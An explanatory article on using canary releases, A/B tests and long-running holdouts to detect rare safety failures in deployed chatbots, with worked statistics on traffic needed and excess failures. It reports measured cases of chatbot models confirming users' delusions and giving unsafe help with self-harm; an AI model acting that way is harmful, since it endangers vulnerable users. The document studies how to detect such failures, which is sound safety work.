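# Holdout groups and randomised A/B tests for detecting rare safety failures in deployed AI models

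## What are a holdout, an A/B test and a rare safety failure?

Holdout groups and A/B tests compare two versions of a product on its real users. Web companies have long used them to learn whether a new page layout or ranking formula does better than the old one. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, reported that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 such experiments a year. A company that runs an AI chatbot can use the same methods to learn whether a new model does more harm than the one it replaces, for example by more often helping users plan suicide or agreeing with their delusions.

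Responses like these are rare, and the old model produces some of them too, so nobody will notice a rise by reading a few hundred transcripts. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk drawing on his work on Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) made the general point that it is seldom clear whether a new model is working or broken. Some answers get better and others get worse, so only a count over many conversations can show whether the new model is worse overall.

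### One update, stage by stage

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its chatbot. Before any user meets the new model, the company's software gives every account a random number from 1 to 1,000, which the account keeps for the whole release. (The figures are invented, though practitioners describe similar ones.)

| Stage | Accounts on the new model | Accounts on the old model | Length |
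|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 11–20 (1%) | all others (99%) | 2 days |
| A/B test | 11–510 (50%) | all others (50%) | 2 weeks |
| Full release with a holdout | 11–1,000 (99%) | 1–10 (1%) | 3 months |
| End of the holdout | 1–1,000 (100%) | none | – |

The first stage is called a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. Its main purpose is to limit damage. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives only 5% of traffic, users see failures on 1% of all requests instead of 20%. A small canary is suited to detecting obvious faults such as crashes. Xu and colleagues treat these early steps purely as risk control, and advise engineers not to wait at 5% for a statistically significant result.

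In the A/B test stage, half the users have the new model and half have the old one, so the company can measure the difference before deciding whether to release. Xu and colleagues recommend running the test for at least a week, partly because a one-day test mostly measures people who use the product every day.

The company then releases the new model and keeps a holdout. *Holdout Experiments*, a guide from the testing-software maker GrowthBook, describes this as moving most users to the new version while a small percentage stay on the original for comparison. In *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, Goetz-Weiss and Cai write that a holdout usually covers 1–5% of traffic and lasts three months or more, and that the company has to set it up in advance. In the example, accounts 1–10 don't get the new model until the end, so the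 company had to pick them before the canary began.

### A holdout is also a randomised experiment

A holdout is a randomised test if chance picked the group, although it is often treated as mere observation. Accounts 1–10 differ from accounts 11–1,000 only in their random number and the model they talk to, as in an A/B test. The word "holdout" should not cover customers who asked to stay on the old model, because they selected themselves. A holdout differs from an A/B test in its split, timing, length and baseline.

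An even split of users gives the most precise estimate. Xu and colleagues note that the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users on the new model. This factor is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.99, so for the same traffic, a 1% holdout gives an estimate with roughly 25 times the variance of an even split. The holdout's extra months of data make up for part of this difference.

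Timing matters more for safety. An A/B test ends before the company decides whether to release the model, so a bad result can stop the release. By the time a holdout produces its first result, 99% of users already have the new model, and the company can only withdraw it. But a holdout lets the company keep comparing the models for months, long enough for slow effects to appear. Xu and colleagues consider a holdout an optional last step, worth running only when there is a definite reason to think users will respond differently over time.

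The oddest feature of a holdout is its frozen baseline. In the design that Goetz-Weiss and Cai describe, the held-back users keep the product as it stood when the holdout began, while everyone else goes on receiving changes. Chatbots change quickly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled GPT-5.1 traffic from 12 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 traffic from 11 December. For most of a three-month holdout begun with GPT-5.1, the company would have been comparing GPT-5 with two updates at once. That is fine if the company wants to know the combined effect of all its changes, but it is a serious flaw if the company wants to know which model to withdraw.

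Holdouts also disadvantage the held-back users, who miss improvements, as GrowthBook mentions. If the new model is safer, these users also spend three months with the more harmful old one.

### Why chance assigns the users, and why both groups run at once

Statisticians call the groups in a comparison its arms. If the company let volunteers try the new model first, that arm would contain mostly enthusiasts, who probably ask for different things than someone in distress. A difference in harmful responses could then come from the users rather than the model. Random assignment doesn't depend on anything about the user, so each arm gets about the same share of teenagers, programmers and people in crisis. Some imbalance remains by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large it tends to be, which makes a statistical test possible.

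In *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), each user enters the holdout with a fixed probability f, independently of the experiment's other random draws. The paper covers products that connect users to one another, where putting one person in the holdout also changes what her contacts experience. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time mostly doesn't have this problem.

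Google's engineers point out that the canary's response to one request can change what the same client sends next, and that the next request may go to the old version. In a chatbot, a conversation that the new model had steered towards danger would then count against the old model. To avoid this, the company in the example assigns whole accounts, and each account keeps its number.

Both arms must also run at the same time. Google advises against before-and-after comparisons, such as releasing the new model to everyone and comparing this month's failures with last month's, because time is one of the largest sources of change in any measurement. For example, comparing the day before a Monday release with the day of the release means comparing a weekend with a working day.

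There is direct evidence of this problem in language models. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that the typical variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, however, the change between models was larger. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during deployments, so some of the variation within them may not come from users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of user-submitted feedback about Anthropic's Claude and found that troubling conversations became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether the new models caused the increase, because the mix of people sending feedback may have shifted, or users may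 have come to trust AI more. If a random group of users had stayed on the older models during those months, the researchers could have compared the two groups directly.

### Counting failures

The failure rate is the share of conversations in which a defined harmful behaviour occurs. Suppose the old model fails in 40 of a million conversations and the new model in 60 of a million. Their failure rates are 4 and 6 per 100,000, and the rate ratio, new divided by old, is 1.5. Excess failures are those that happened because users had the new model. The new arm would have had 40 failures at the old rate, so the best estimate of the excess is 20.

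That estimate may be due to chance. Before looking at any data, the company should decide how much power the test needs and how high a false alarm rate it will accept. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. With 80% power to detect a doubling, a company would catch about 80 of every 100 updates that double the failure rate. A false alarm is a signal of harm when the rate has not risen. With a fixed amount of traffic, the company can increase power only by accepting more false alarms. In the early stages of rolling out a change, LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of letting through a change that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues justify this by LinkedIn's ability to identify bad experiments quickly. This justification is weaker for a chatbot developer, because a harmful answer in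 a private conversation doesn't automatically alert the company.

A grader is a person or model that labels whether a conversation contains the failure. With millions of conversations to check, the grader is usually another language model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, and Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 after a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are this rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases.

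Finally, a failure rate depends on the unit counted, which can be turns (single responses), conversations or users. Suppose each arm has 100,000 conversations, averaging 10 turns with the old model and 20 with the new one. The old model fails in 10 conversations and the new model in 15, once in each. The new model's failure rate is then 50% higher per conversation but 25% lower per turn (0.75 per 100,000 turns against 1). A team has to choose its unit before seeing the figures, because otherwise it can report whichever result it prefers.

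The choice of unit also determines which failures a test can detect. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages involving clear suicide or self-harm risk, but only 86% of the time in tests with long conversations. The second test also had stricter criteria, such as whether the model asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a grader that reads only single responses would miss failures that develop gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become visible only across several separate conversations, so the user is the only sensible unit for detecting them.

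### How rare the failures are

Many published rates describe what users write to the model rather than how the model replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October shares still held in February, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have conversations indicating suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published no newer shares in that update or in its May 2026 post.

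All of those are risky conversations, and the model may have answered well in most of them. OpenAI said responses that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent than with the August version of GPT-5, but it did not give the rate for either version or say whether the two ran side by side.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. They rated about one in 1,300 (0.076%) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, a label for replies that confirm delusions or supply fabricated information. Another measure, at 0.048% of conversations, showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They regard this figure as a lower bound because people seldom return to report what happened next. Williams and colleagues found a rarer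 failure, unsafe help with self-harm, in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses.

OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages, but this figure and the rate of 3.7 bad responses per 100,000 come from different months, models and definitions. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show that the model mishandles one such message in fourteen. Failure rates on test sets call for similar caution. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model gave acceptable answers to only 27% of the mental health prompts, but OpenAI had built that set from cases that its models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

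A randomised comparison avoids most of this trouble. The share of bad responses in an arm is the share of risky conversations multiplied by the share of those that the model mishandles. Random assignment makes the share of risky conversations about equal in both arms at the start, so an early difference in bad responses suggests that the models differ in how often they mishandle such conversations. Over months, a model may also change the share of risky conversations by making people dependent on it, and that effect would also show up in a comparison with a holdout.

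### Failures too serious to count

The discussion so far has been about whether failures became more frequent. That makes sense for bad replies to distressed users, which happen every day under any model now in use. But if a model gives someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, even one case is too many, so a test that needs twenty such cases to detect harm is inadequate.

Engineering papers briefly address this distinction. Google notes in a footnote that its calculation of how much damage a canary can do covers only availability, not incidents such as a data leak. Xu and colleagues built a floor into their risk formula so that a sufficiently bad change counts as too risky however few users it reaches. A catastrophic failure may also be too rare to show up in a test. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing among 1 million.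 Williams and colleagues, who test a new model before release by having it write the next reply in old conversations, concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss it. A developer has to rely on adversarial testing and safeguards against such failures before the canary, and afterwards has to treat a single confirmed case as grounds to stop.

Some failures that many people would call unacceptable in any quantity still need to be measured as rates. Williams and colleagues track disallowed sexual content involving minors this way. Neither the old model nor the new one has a rate of zero, so a developer that refuses on principle to compare them will not learn whether the new one is worse. The developer has to act on every case it finds and also keep measuring the rate.

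## How much traffic does each design need, and how many people does it expose?

A company needs a great many conversations to measure a rare failure, and the new model has to handle some of them. Every design therefore needs a certain amount of traffic before the company can tell that the failure rate has risen, and does some harm through the excess failures that occur in the meantime. A short calculation gives both amounts. The easiest case to start with is a single model that has not failed yet.

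### When no failures have appeared

Suppose a company tests a new model in n conversations and finds no failures. If the conversations are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper 95% confidence bound, a method called the rule of three. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

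Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. It also works for subgroups, but the upper limit is much higher. If 30 of the 3,000 conversations were with teenagers, the company can only rule out failure rates above 1 in 10 for them.

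*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean trials a developer needs to rule out a given failure rate, and how often a model with that rate would pass the tests developers use today. The last two columns use the sizes of AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, and of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to keep the chance of a pass under 5% | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result with 2,100 prompts |
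|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Kaur calls it a false certification when a model with the stated failure rate produces a clean result. The 5% is the chance that a model this bad passes. The chance that a passing model is this bad is a different number, because it also depends on how common bad models were to begin with.

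These figures also assume that the test prompts resemble what users write. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Finding no failures on such a set therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur adds that the sets might resemble the requests of real attackers, for which no large public collection exists. A test on live traffic avoids this problem because the users supply the prompts.

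Requiring zero failures is the wrong standard when the old model already produces the failure. Williams and colleagues found unsafe help with self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. At that rate, 300,000 responses would contain about 11 failures, and a company that found none should suspect that its grader missed some. A company that required 300,000 conversations without a failure would also reject 95% of models that fail once in 100,000, even if the model already in use fails just as often.

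When failures are rare and the test is small, a single failure isn't decisive either. Kaur considers 520 prompts and two possible failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, and exactly one failure multiplies them by 1.54, so neither is strong evidence. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures. To interpret a count, the company needs to know what count to expect, and the old model is the best guide to that.

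### Comparing two models

Comparing two models takes far more traffic than ruling out a high failure rate in one. According to Kaur, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per arm, using a one-sided test (one that looks for a change in only one direction) with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. That is about twelve times the 299 prompts without a failure that would rule out a 1% failure rate. None of the eight suites is large enough for this comparison, as their power ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%.

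The comparison is harder because the company has to tell two counts apart, and chance affects both. With 3,679 prompts per arm, one model would fail about 37 times and the other about 18. When failures are rare and independent, the number in an arm follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. An arm that averages 18 failures therefore has a standard deviation of √18, or about 4, so a count of 14 or 22 would not be unusual.

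A failure count with mean m has a standard deviation of √m, so the arm with more failures is also noisier, which complicates the algebra. Taking the square root of each count avoids this problem. The slope of √x at x = m is 1/(2√m), so the square root of the count has a standard deviation of about √m × 1/(2√m) = ½, whatever the mean.

Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of conversations with the old and new models, r₀ and r₁ their failure rates, and X₀ and X₁ the numbers of failures. Then √(X₀/n₀) has a mean of about √r₀ and a variance of 1/(4n₀), and likewise for the new model. The difference between the two,

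D = √(X₁/n₁) − √(X₀/n₀),

has a mean of √r₁ − √r₀ and a variance of ¼(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The company raises an alarm when D is more than z_α standard deviations above zero. For a 5% false alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. To have 80% power, the true difference has to lie a further z_β = 0.842 standard deviations above that line. So the company needs

√r₁ − √r₀ = (z_α + z_β) × ½√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

and squaring and rearranging gives the required traffic:

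**n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁) = (z_α + z_β)² / [4(√r₁ − √r₀)²]**

The left side is the effective size of the comparison. With equal arms, it is half the size of one arm. If one arm is much larger than the other, it is slightly less than the size of the smaller arm. For example, arms of 1 million and 99 million conversations give an effective size of 990,000. Enlarging the larger arm further adds almost nothing, so the size of the smaller arm limits what a canary or a holdout can detect.

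For Kaur's example, the formula gives 3,603 prompts per arm, 2% below the published figure. An exact test provides a stricter check. If both models fail equally often, each failure independently has probability n₁/(n₀ + n₁) of falling in the new arm. Given the total number of failures, the binomial distribution gives the probability that the new arm would have at least as many failures as were observed there.

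*Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, by Gu, Ng and colleagues, tabulates sample sizes for this exact test and several alternatives. To detect a doubling with equal arms, a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, the exact test needs enough traffic for 27 expected failures at the lower rate, compared with 25 from the formula above. The exact test needs slightly more because failures come in whole numbers, and no whole-number threshold produces false alarms exactly 5% of the time. In the paper's simulations, its actual false alarm rate was 4.0%. The square-root formula that Gu and colleagues derived gives 29, which is more than necessary, since it delivered 94% power in their simulations.

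Geneticists face the same problem when they count traces of a gene in two tissue samples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data*, simulated a doubling from 30 expected counts to 60, with an intended false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The square-root test detected the doubling 48% of the time, the exact test 43%, and a test based on logarithms 51%. Chen and colleagues recommend the logarithmic test, but it is a poor choice for safety failures because it raises too many false alarms when counts are low. When both samples had only 5 expected counts, it raised false alarms in 18.5 of every 1,000 runs, while the square-root test stayed close to the intended 1.

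### One doubling under three designs

Suppose the old model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 2. The company grades every conversation without error, accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 80% power. The right side of the formula is then

6.18 / [4 × (0.004472 − 0.003162)²] ≈ 901,000.

Let N be the total number of conversations and f the share that goes to the new model. The left side becomes f(1 − f)N, so the company needs N = 901,000/[f(1 − f)] conversations.

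The new model handles fN conversations, each with an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of failure. Since fN is 901,000/(1 − f), the expected number of excess failures by the end of the test is about **9/(1 − f)**.

| Design | Share on the new model | Conversations needed | Time at 10 million conversations a day | Conversations with the new model | Excess failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1% | 91 million | 9.1 days | 0.9 million | 9 |
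| Half-and-half A/B test | 50% | 3.6 million | 9 hours | 1.8 million | 18 |
| Holdout | 99% | 91 million | 9.1 days | 90 million | 900 |

The canary and the holdout take equally long because f(1 − f) is the same for 1% and 99%. But the holdout does about a hundred times as much harm, because it gives the new model to 99% of users and the canary gives it to only 1%. Algolia's *how traffic splits affect results*, documentation for a search product, reports that a 90/10 test needs about 2.78 times the traffic of a 50/50 test. This matches the ratio of f(1 − f) for the two splits, which is 0.25 divided by 0.09.

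The counts behind the table are small enough to check by hand. During the canary, the old model fails about 900 times, so the company can estimate its failure rate to within a few percent. The company can then count the new model's failures in the 910,000 canary conversations. It would expect 9 if the new model fails at the same rate as the old one. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more, it would have about a 4.5% chance of a false alarm. If the new model fails at twice the old rate, the company would expect 18 failures and would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least 15.

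Unusually few failures in the holdout, which still uses the old model, suggest that the new model is worse. The new model fails about 1,800 times in 90 million conversations, so the 910,000 holdout conversations should contain about 18 failures if the old model fails at the same rate. The company raises an alarm if it finds 11 or fewer. This happens about 5% of the time if the two models fail equally often, and 79% of the time if the old model fails half as often. The approximation noticeably underestimates the traffic needed only for the half-and-half test, where the exact test needs about 4 million conversations instead of 3.6 million.

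The canary leads to half as many excess failures as the half-and-half A/B test, but concentrates them in fewer people. If 10 million people each have one conversation a day, the canary gives the new model to 100,000 people for nine days, and each runs an added risk of 9 in 100,000 over that time. The A/B test gives the new model to about 1.8 million people for one conversation each, at an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per person. The holdout exposes 9.9 million people, and each runs the same added risk as a person in the canary.

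Harm also continues after the alarm, while engineers investigate and restore the old model. Each day of delay adds one excess failure in the canary, 50 in the half-and-half test and 99 in the holdout. At this level of power, each design has a one-in-five chance of missing a doubling of the failure rate. If an A/B test misses it, the company will probably release the model to everyone, and the table leaves out the failures that follow.

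### Schedules that companies actually use

A company should not decide after nine hours, because that might cover only one continent's working day. Xu and colleagues advise running an A/B test for at least a week. In one week the test would collect 70 million conversations, and a doubled failure rate would cause 350 excess failures unless the company checks the results along the way and stops early. The holdout's disadvantage is therefore smaller in practice than in the table, though its 900 excess failures are still well above 350.

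Running a test for longer does let it detect smaller rises. Solving the formula for r₁ gives the smallest rise that a test of fixed length can detect with 80% power. With 10 million conversations a day and an old rate of 1 in 100,000, an evenly split A/B test can detect a 20% rise in one week and a 14% rise in two. A 1% holdout that runs for 90 days can detect only a 28% rise. Each day of the even split provides as much information as 25 days of the holdout, so the 90-day holdout provides less information than four days of the A/B test.

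A two-day canary at 1% has almost no chance of detecting a modest rise in a failure this rare. In its 200,000 conversations, the new model would fail twice on average at the old rate, or four times if the rate doubled. The company would detect the doubling about three times in ten, and could rely on the canary only if the rate tripled or quadrupled.

Short canaries are still useful for catching gross faults, but a company that wants its canary to detect rare failures should make it larger. In the example, going from 1% to 10% of traffic cuts the test from nine days to one and raises the expected excess failures only from 9.1 to 10. The larger canary exposes more people each day but runs for fewer days, and the two effects nearly cancel until the new model's share becomes large. The reason to start at 1% is that the new model might have a fault far worse than a doubling of the failure rate,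 which would hurt ten times as many people in its first hour at 10%.

Size matters much more for a holdout. Keeping 5% of users on the old model instead of 1% would cut the time to detection from 9.1 days to 1.9 and the excess failures from 900 to 180, but five times as many users would go without the new model.

### Rarer failures and smaller rises

If the failure is a hundred times rarer, rising from 1 to 2 in 10 million conversations, each design needs a hundred times as much traffic. At 10 million conversations a day, a half-and-half test takes 36 days, and a 1% canary or holdout takes about 910 days, or two and a half years.

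Neither design is practical for a company that replaces its models as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1. Even an A/B test with equal groups would not finish before the next model arrived, and a holdout would still be running after many later models had been released. A company with 100 million conversations a day, however, could finish the A/B test in four days, though its holdout would still need three months.

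The excess failures do not change at all. With ρ for the rate ratio r₁/r₀, their expected number is

[(z_α + z_β)²/4] × (√ρ + 1)/(√ρ − 1) × 1/(1 − f),

and the old rate r₀ has dropped out. When a failure is a hundred times rarer, the company waits a hundred times longer and sees the same number of people harmed. It follows that no split, however cautious, can bring the expected excess for a doubling below nine at this power and false alarm rate. If each failure is a death, a company that waits for this test has in effect agreed to about nine more deaths before it acts. It can lower the number by tolerating more false alarms: at a 20% false alarm rate, the minimum is about four.

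Smaller rises in the failure rate take more traffic to detect, so a test exposes more people before it finds them. The next table keeps the old rate at 1 in 100,000 and the traffic at 10 million conversations a day.

| Rise in the failure rate | Half-and-half: days | 1% canary or holdout: days | Excess failures: canary | Excess failures: half-and-half | Excess failures: holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
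| 100% | 0.4 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 900 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 171 | 34 | 68 | 3,400 |
| 10% | 26 | 655 | 66 | 130 | 6,500 |

A 10% rise in the failure rate causes a tenth as many excess failures per conversation as a doubling, but about seven times as many in total before the company can detect it. Halving the rise halves the excess failures per conversation but roughly quadruples the traffic needed to detect it. Slight deteriorations are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, and a company that released several in a row could end up with a much worse model without any single test detecting a problem.

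Most companies will also need more traffic than these tables suggest, because they look for more than one kind of failure. If a company tests separately for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, as many as Williams and colleagues tracked, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, a harmless update will set off one false alarm on average. The company can bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5% by allowing 0.25% for each kind. This raises z_α to 2.81 and multiplies both the traffic and the excess failures by about 2.2. The 1% canary or holdout then takes 20 days instead of nine, and the holdout's excess failures rise from 900 to more than 1,900. Companies will need still more traffic if they grade only a sample of conversations or if failures cluster in a few users.

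### What a holdout saves

For detecting harm from one known update, then, a holdout is the worst of the three designs. It is as slow as a canary of the same size, 25 times slower than an even split, and causes far more excess failures than either. The case for using one to judge a single update rests on its one advantage, that it does not delay the release. (Measuring the combined effect of many updates is a separate use.)

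Delaying the release of a safer model can also do harm. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate, from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 conversations. During a week-long A/B test, the half of users who stay on the old model have 35 million conversations, with about 175 failures that the new model would have avoided. If the company had released the new model at once and kept a 1% holdout, only three or four such failures would have occurred that week.

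At 10 million conversations a day, if the update halves the failure rate, releasing it first and keeping a holdout prevents about 170 failures compared with a week-long A/B test. If the update doubles the rate, releasing first causes about 550 more failures than the A/B test (900 excess failures instead of 350). On these numbers, releasing first reduces harm only if updates that halve the rate are more than three times as common as updates that double it. A developer with a long record of safer updates might believe they are, but it would still do better with a shorter A/B test. An even split detects the doubling within a day, and a one-day delay would add only about 25 failures if the new model is safer.

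### Forecasting instead of waiting

With all of these designs, the company learns nothing until people are harmed. Some researchers have tried to get information from conversations in which nothing went wrong. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer may still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimate this chance for each question, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model produces a particular harmful text.

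The method then extrapolates from the ten questions with the highest chances. It converts each question's chance, p, to a score of −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics used to study events such as record floods, suggests that the highest score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. A line fitted to 1,000 questions can therefore be used to forecast the chance for the most dangerous question among 100,000.

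In tests about making dangerous chemicals and biological agents, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also forecast how often questions would exceed a set level of danger, and those forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

The forecasts are far too coarse to reveal a doubling. The paper's closest test to a comparison between models used the forecasts to pick which of two models would write the more effective attack, given a fixed budget. The picks were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Even when the true difference was more than a hundredfold, they were correct only 79% of the time.

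The method is more promising for failures that no company could count in time, such as the one-in-10-million failure. A developer can apply it before release, without exposing any users, and a tenfold error matters less when the alternative is waiting two and a half years. But Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and only to questions of the same kind as those they tested. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk, though they have not tested this.

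## What can a long-running holdout detect that a short test cannot?

A long-running holdout can in principle detect three kinds of harm that a short A/B test can miss: harm that builds up in small steps over many releases, harm that takes months of use to develop, and harm that two changes cause only in combination. The A/B test can miss these because it compares two neighbouring versions for a week or two. Other methods can often detect the same harms with fewer resources. A holdout is a poor way to judge a single update, because an A/B test measures the same difference sooner and harms fewer people.

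### Harm that builds up over many releases

Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company then releases ten successors, each with a failure rate 10% higher than the one before. The tenth successor fails in about 2.6 of every 100,000 conversations (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

The square-root formula implies that a test that splits traffic evenly needs about 260 million conversations, or 26 days at 10 million a day, to detect the first step with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. A one-week test would detect the step only 36% of the time. If the company tracks 20 kinds of failure and allows a 0.25% false alarm rate for each, the chance falls to 6%, and about nine of the ten releases would pass.

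Now suppose the company froze a 1% holdout on the original model before the first release. After the tenth, it is comparing rates of 1 and 2.6 per 100,000, which takes

6.18 / [4 × (0.005093 − 0.003162)²] ÷ (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 42 million conversations,

or about four days of traffic. This figure is rough because the counts are so small. The holdout's 420,000 conversations would contain about four failures, against 11 if the original model were as bad as the tenth release. A company that raises an alarm at five or fewer would have a 4% false alarm rate and would detect the rise 75% of the time.

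| Releases since the holdout began | Failure rate relative to the original | Days for a 1% holdout to detect the total rise | Days for a half-and-half test to detect the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 655 | 26 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 66 | 21 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4 | 11 |

The holdout is useless after one release, but after six releases it detects the increase faster than the A/B test does. If the company made a release every month and pooled all the data since the start, it would have a better than 80% chance of noticing the increase by the end of the fourth month, when the rate is 46% above the original.

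The holdout's advantage comes from its frozen baseline, but a company can compare against an old baseline without running a holdout for months. After the tenth release, it could split its users evenly between the newest model and the original. This would need only 1.7 million conversations, but it would move half the users back to a model they had left ten releases ago. Moving back only 1% of users would take 42 million conversations, the same as the holdout. For harm that shows up immediately in the model's replies, a reverse test like this every few months works nearly as well as a standing holdout. The holdout's remaining advantage is that it is already running, so nobody has to suspect a problem before testing for it.

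The company could also add up the results of its ten one-week A/B tests, which together cover 700 million conversations. If it had released every model regardless of its result, the combined rise would be about five standard deviations above zero. But companies release the models that pass. Goetz-Weiss and Cai describe the resulting bias, the winner's curse: a change that passes has often benefited from chance, so the sum of the measured gains overstates the true gain. In *Holdouts*, a guide written for the testing-software maker Eppo, Martini (2023) considers it a cause for celebration if a holdout confirms 80% of the sum.

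With safety failures, the same bias makes the harm look too small. Among releases that raise the rate from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000, a 10% increase, and still pass a one-week test, the average measured increase is about 5%. A company could treat a running total of such results as a reason to make a proper comparison with the original model, but it should not use the total as an estimate of the harm.

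### Harm that appears only after long use

A user might come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or gradually adopt a false belief that it keeps confirming. If such harm takes 60 days to develop, a two-week test won't show it, however many users take part.

The broadest evidence on how effects change over time comes from web platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that effects seldom change direction between the short and the long run. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Effects change in size more often. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

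The reversals that do happen tend to involve a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a news feed with fewer of its quality protections, such as the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active. A one-month test would have suggested that the protections reduced activity, when they increased it in the long run.

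This is the closest precedent for a chatbot developer deciding whether a safety measure is worth the drop in usage. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Facebook was measuring activity. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that the published record is selective. Companies usually stop an experiment early when it is going very badly, so few of the worst changes have long-run data.

A short test also leaves out everyone who doesn't log in while it runs. Someone who uses a chatbot only in a crisis, perhaps twice a year, is much more likely to appear in a three-month holdout than in a one-week test.

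A holdout has to run for longer than the harm takes to develop. If the harm takes 60 days, a 90-day holdout leaves 30 days for counting failures. That is enough to detect a 50% rise in failures if the holdout receives 1% of 10 million daily conversations. A 90-day canary would reveal the same harm while exposing far fewer people, but it would delay the release by three months, so a company that replaces its models every month or two is unlikely to choose it.

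A harder problem is telling why the difference between the arms has widened. Users may have been talking to the newer models for longer, or the company may have just released a worse one. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open challenge, since many long experiments test a product that keeps changing.

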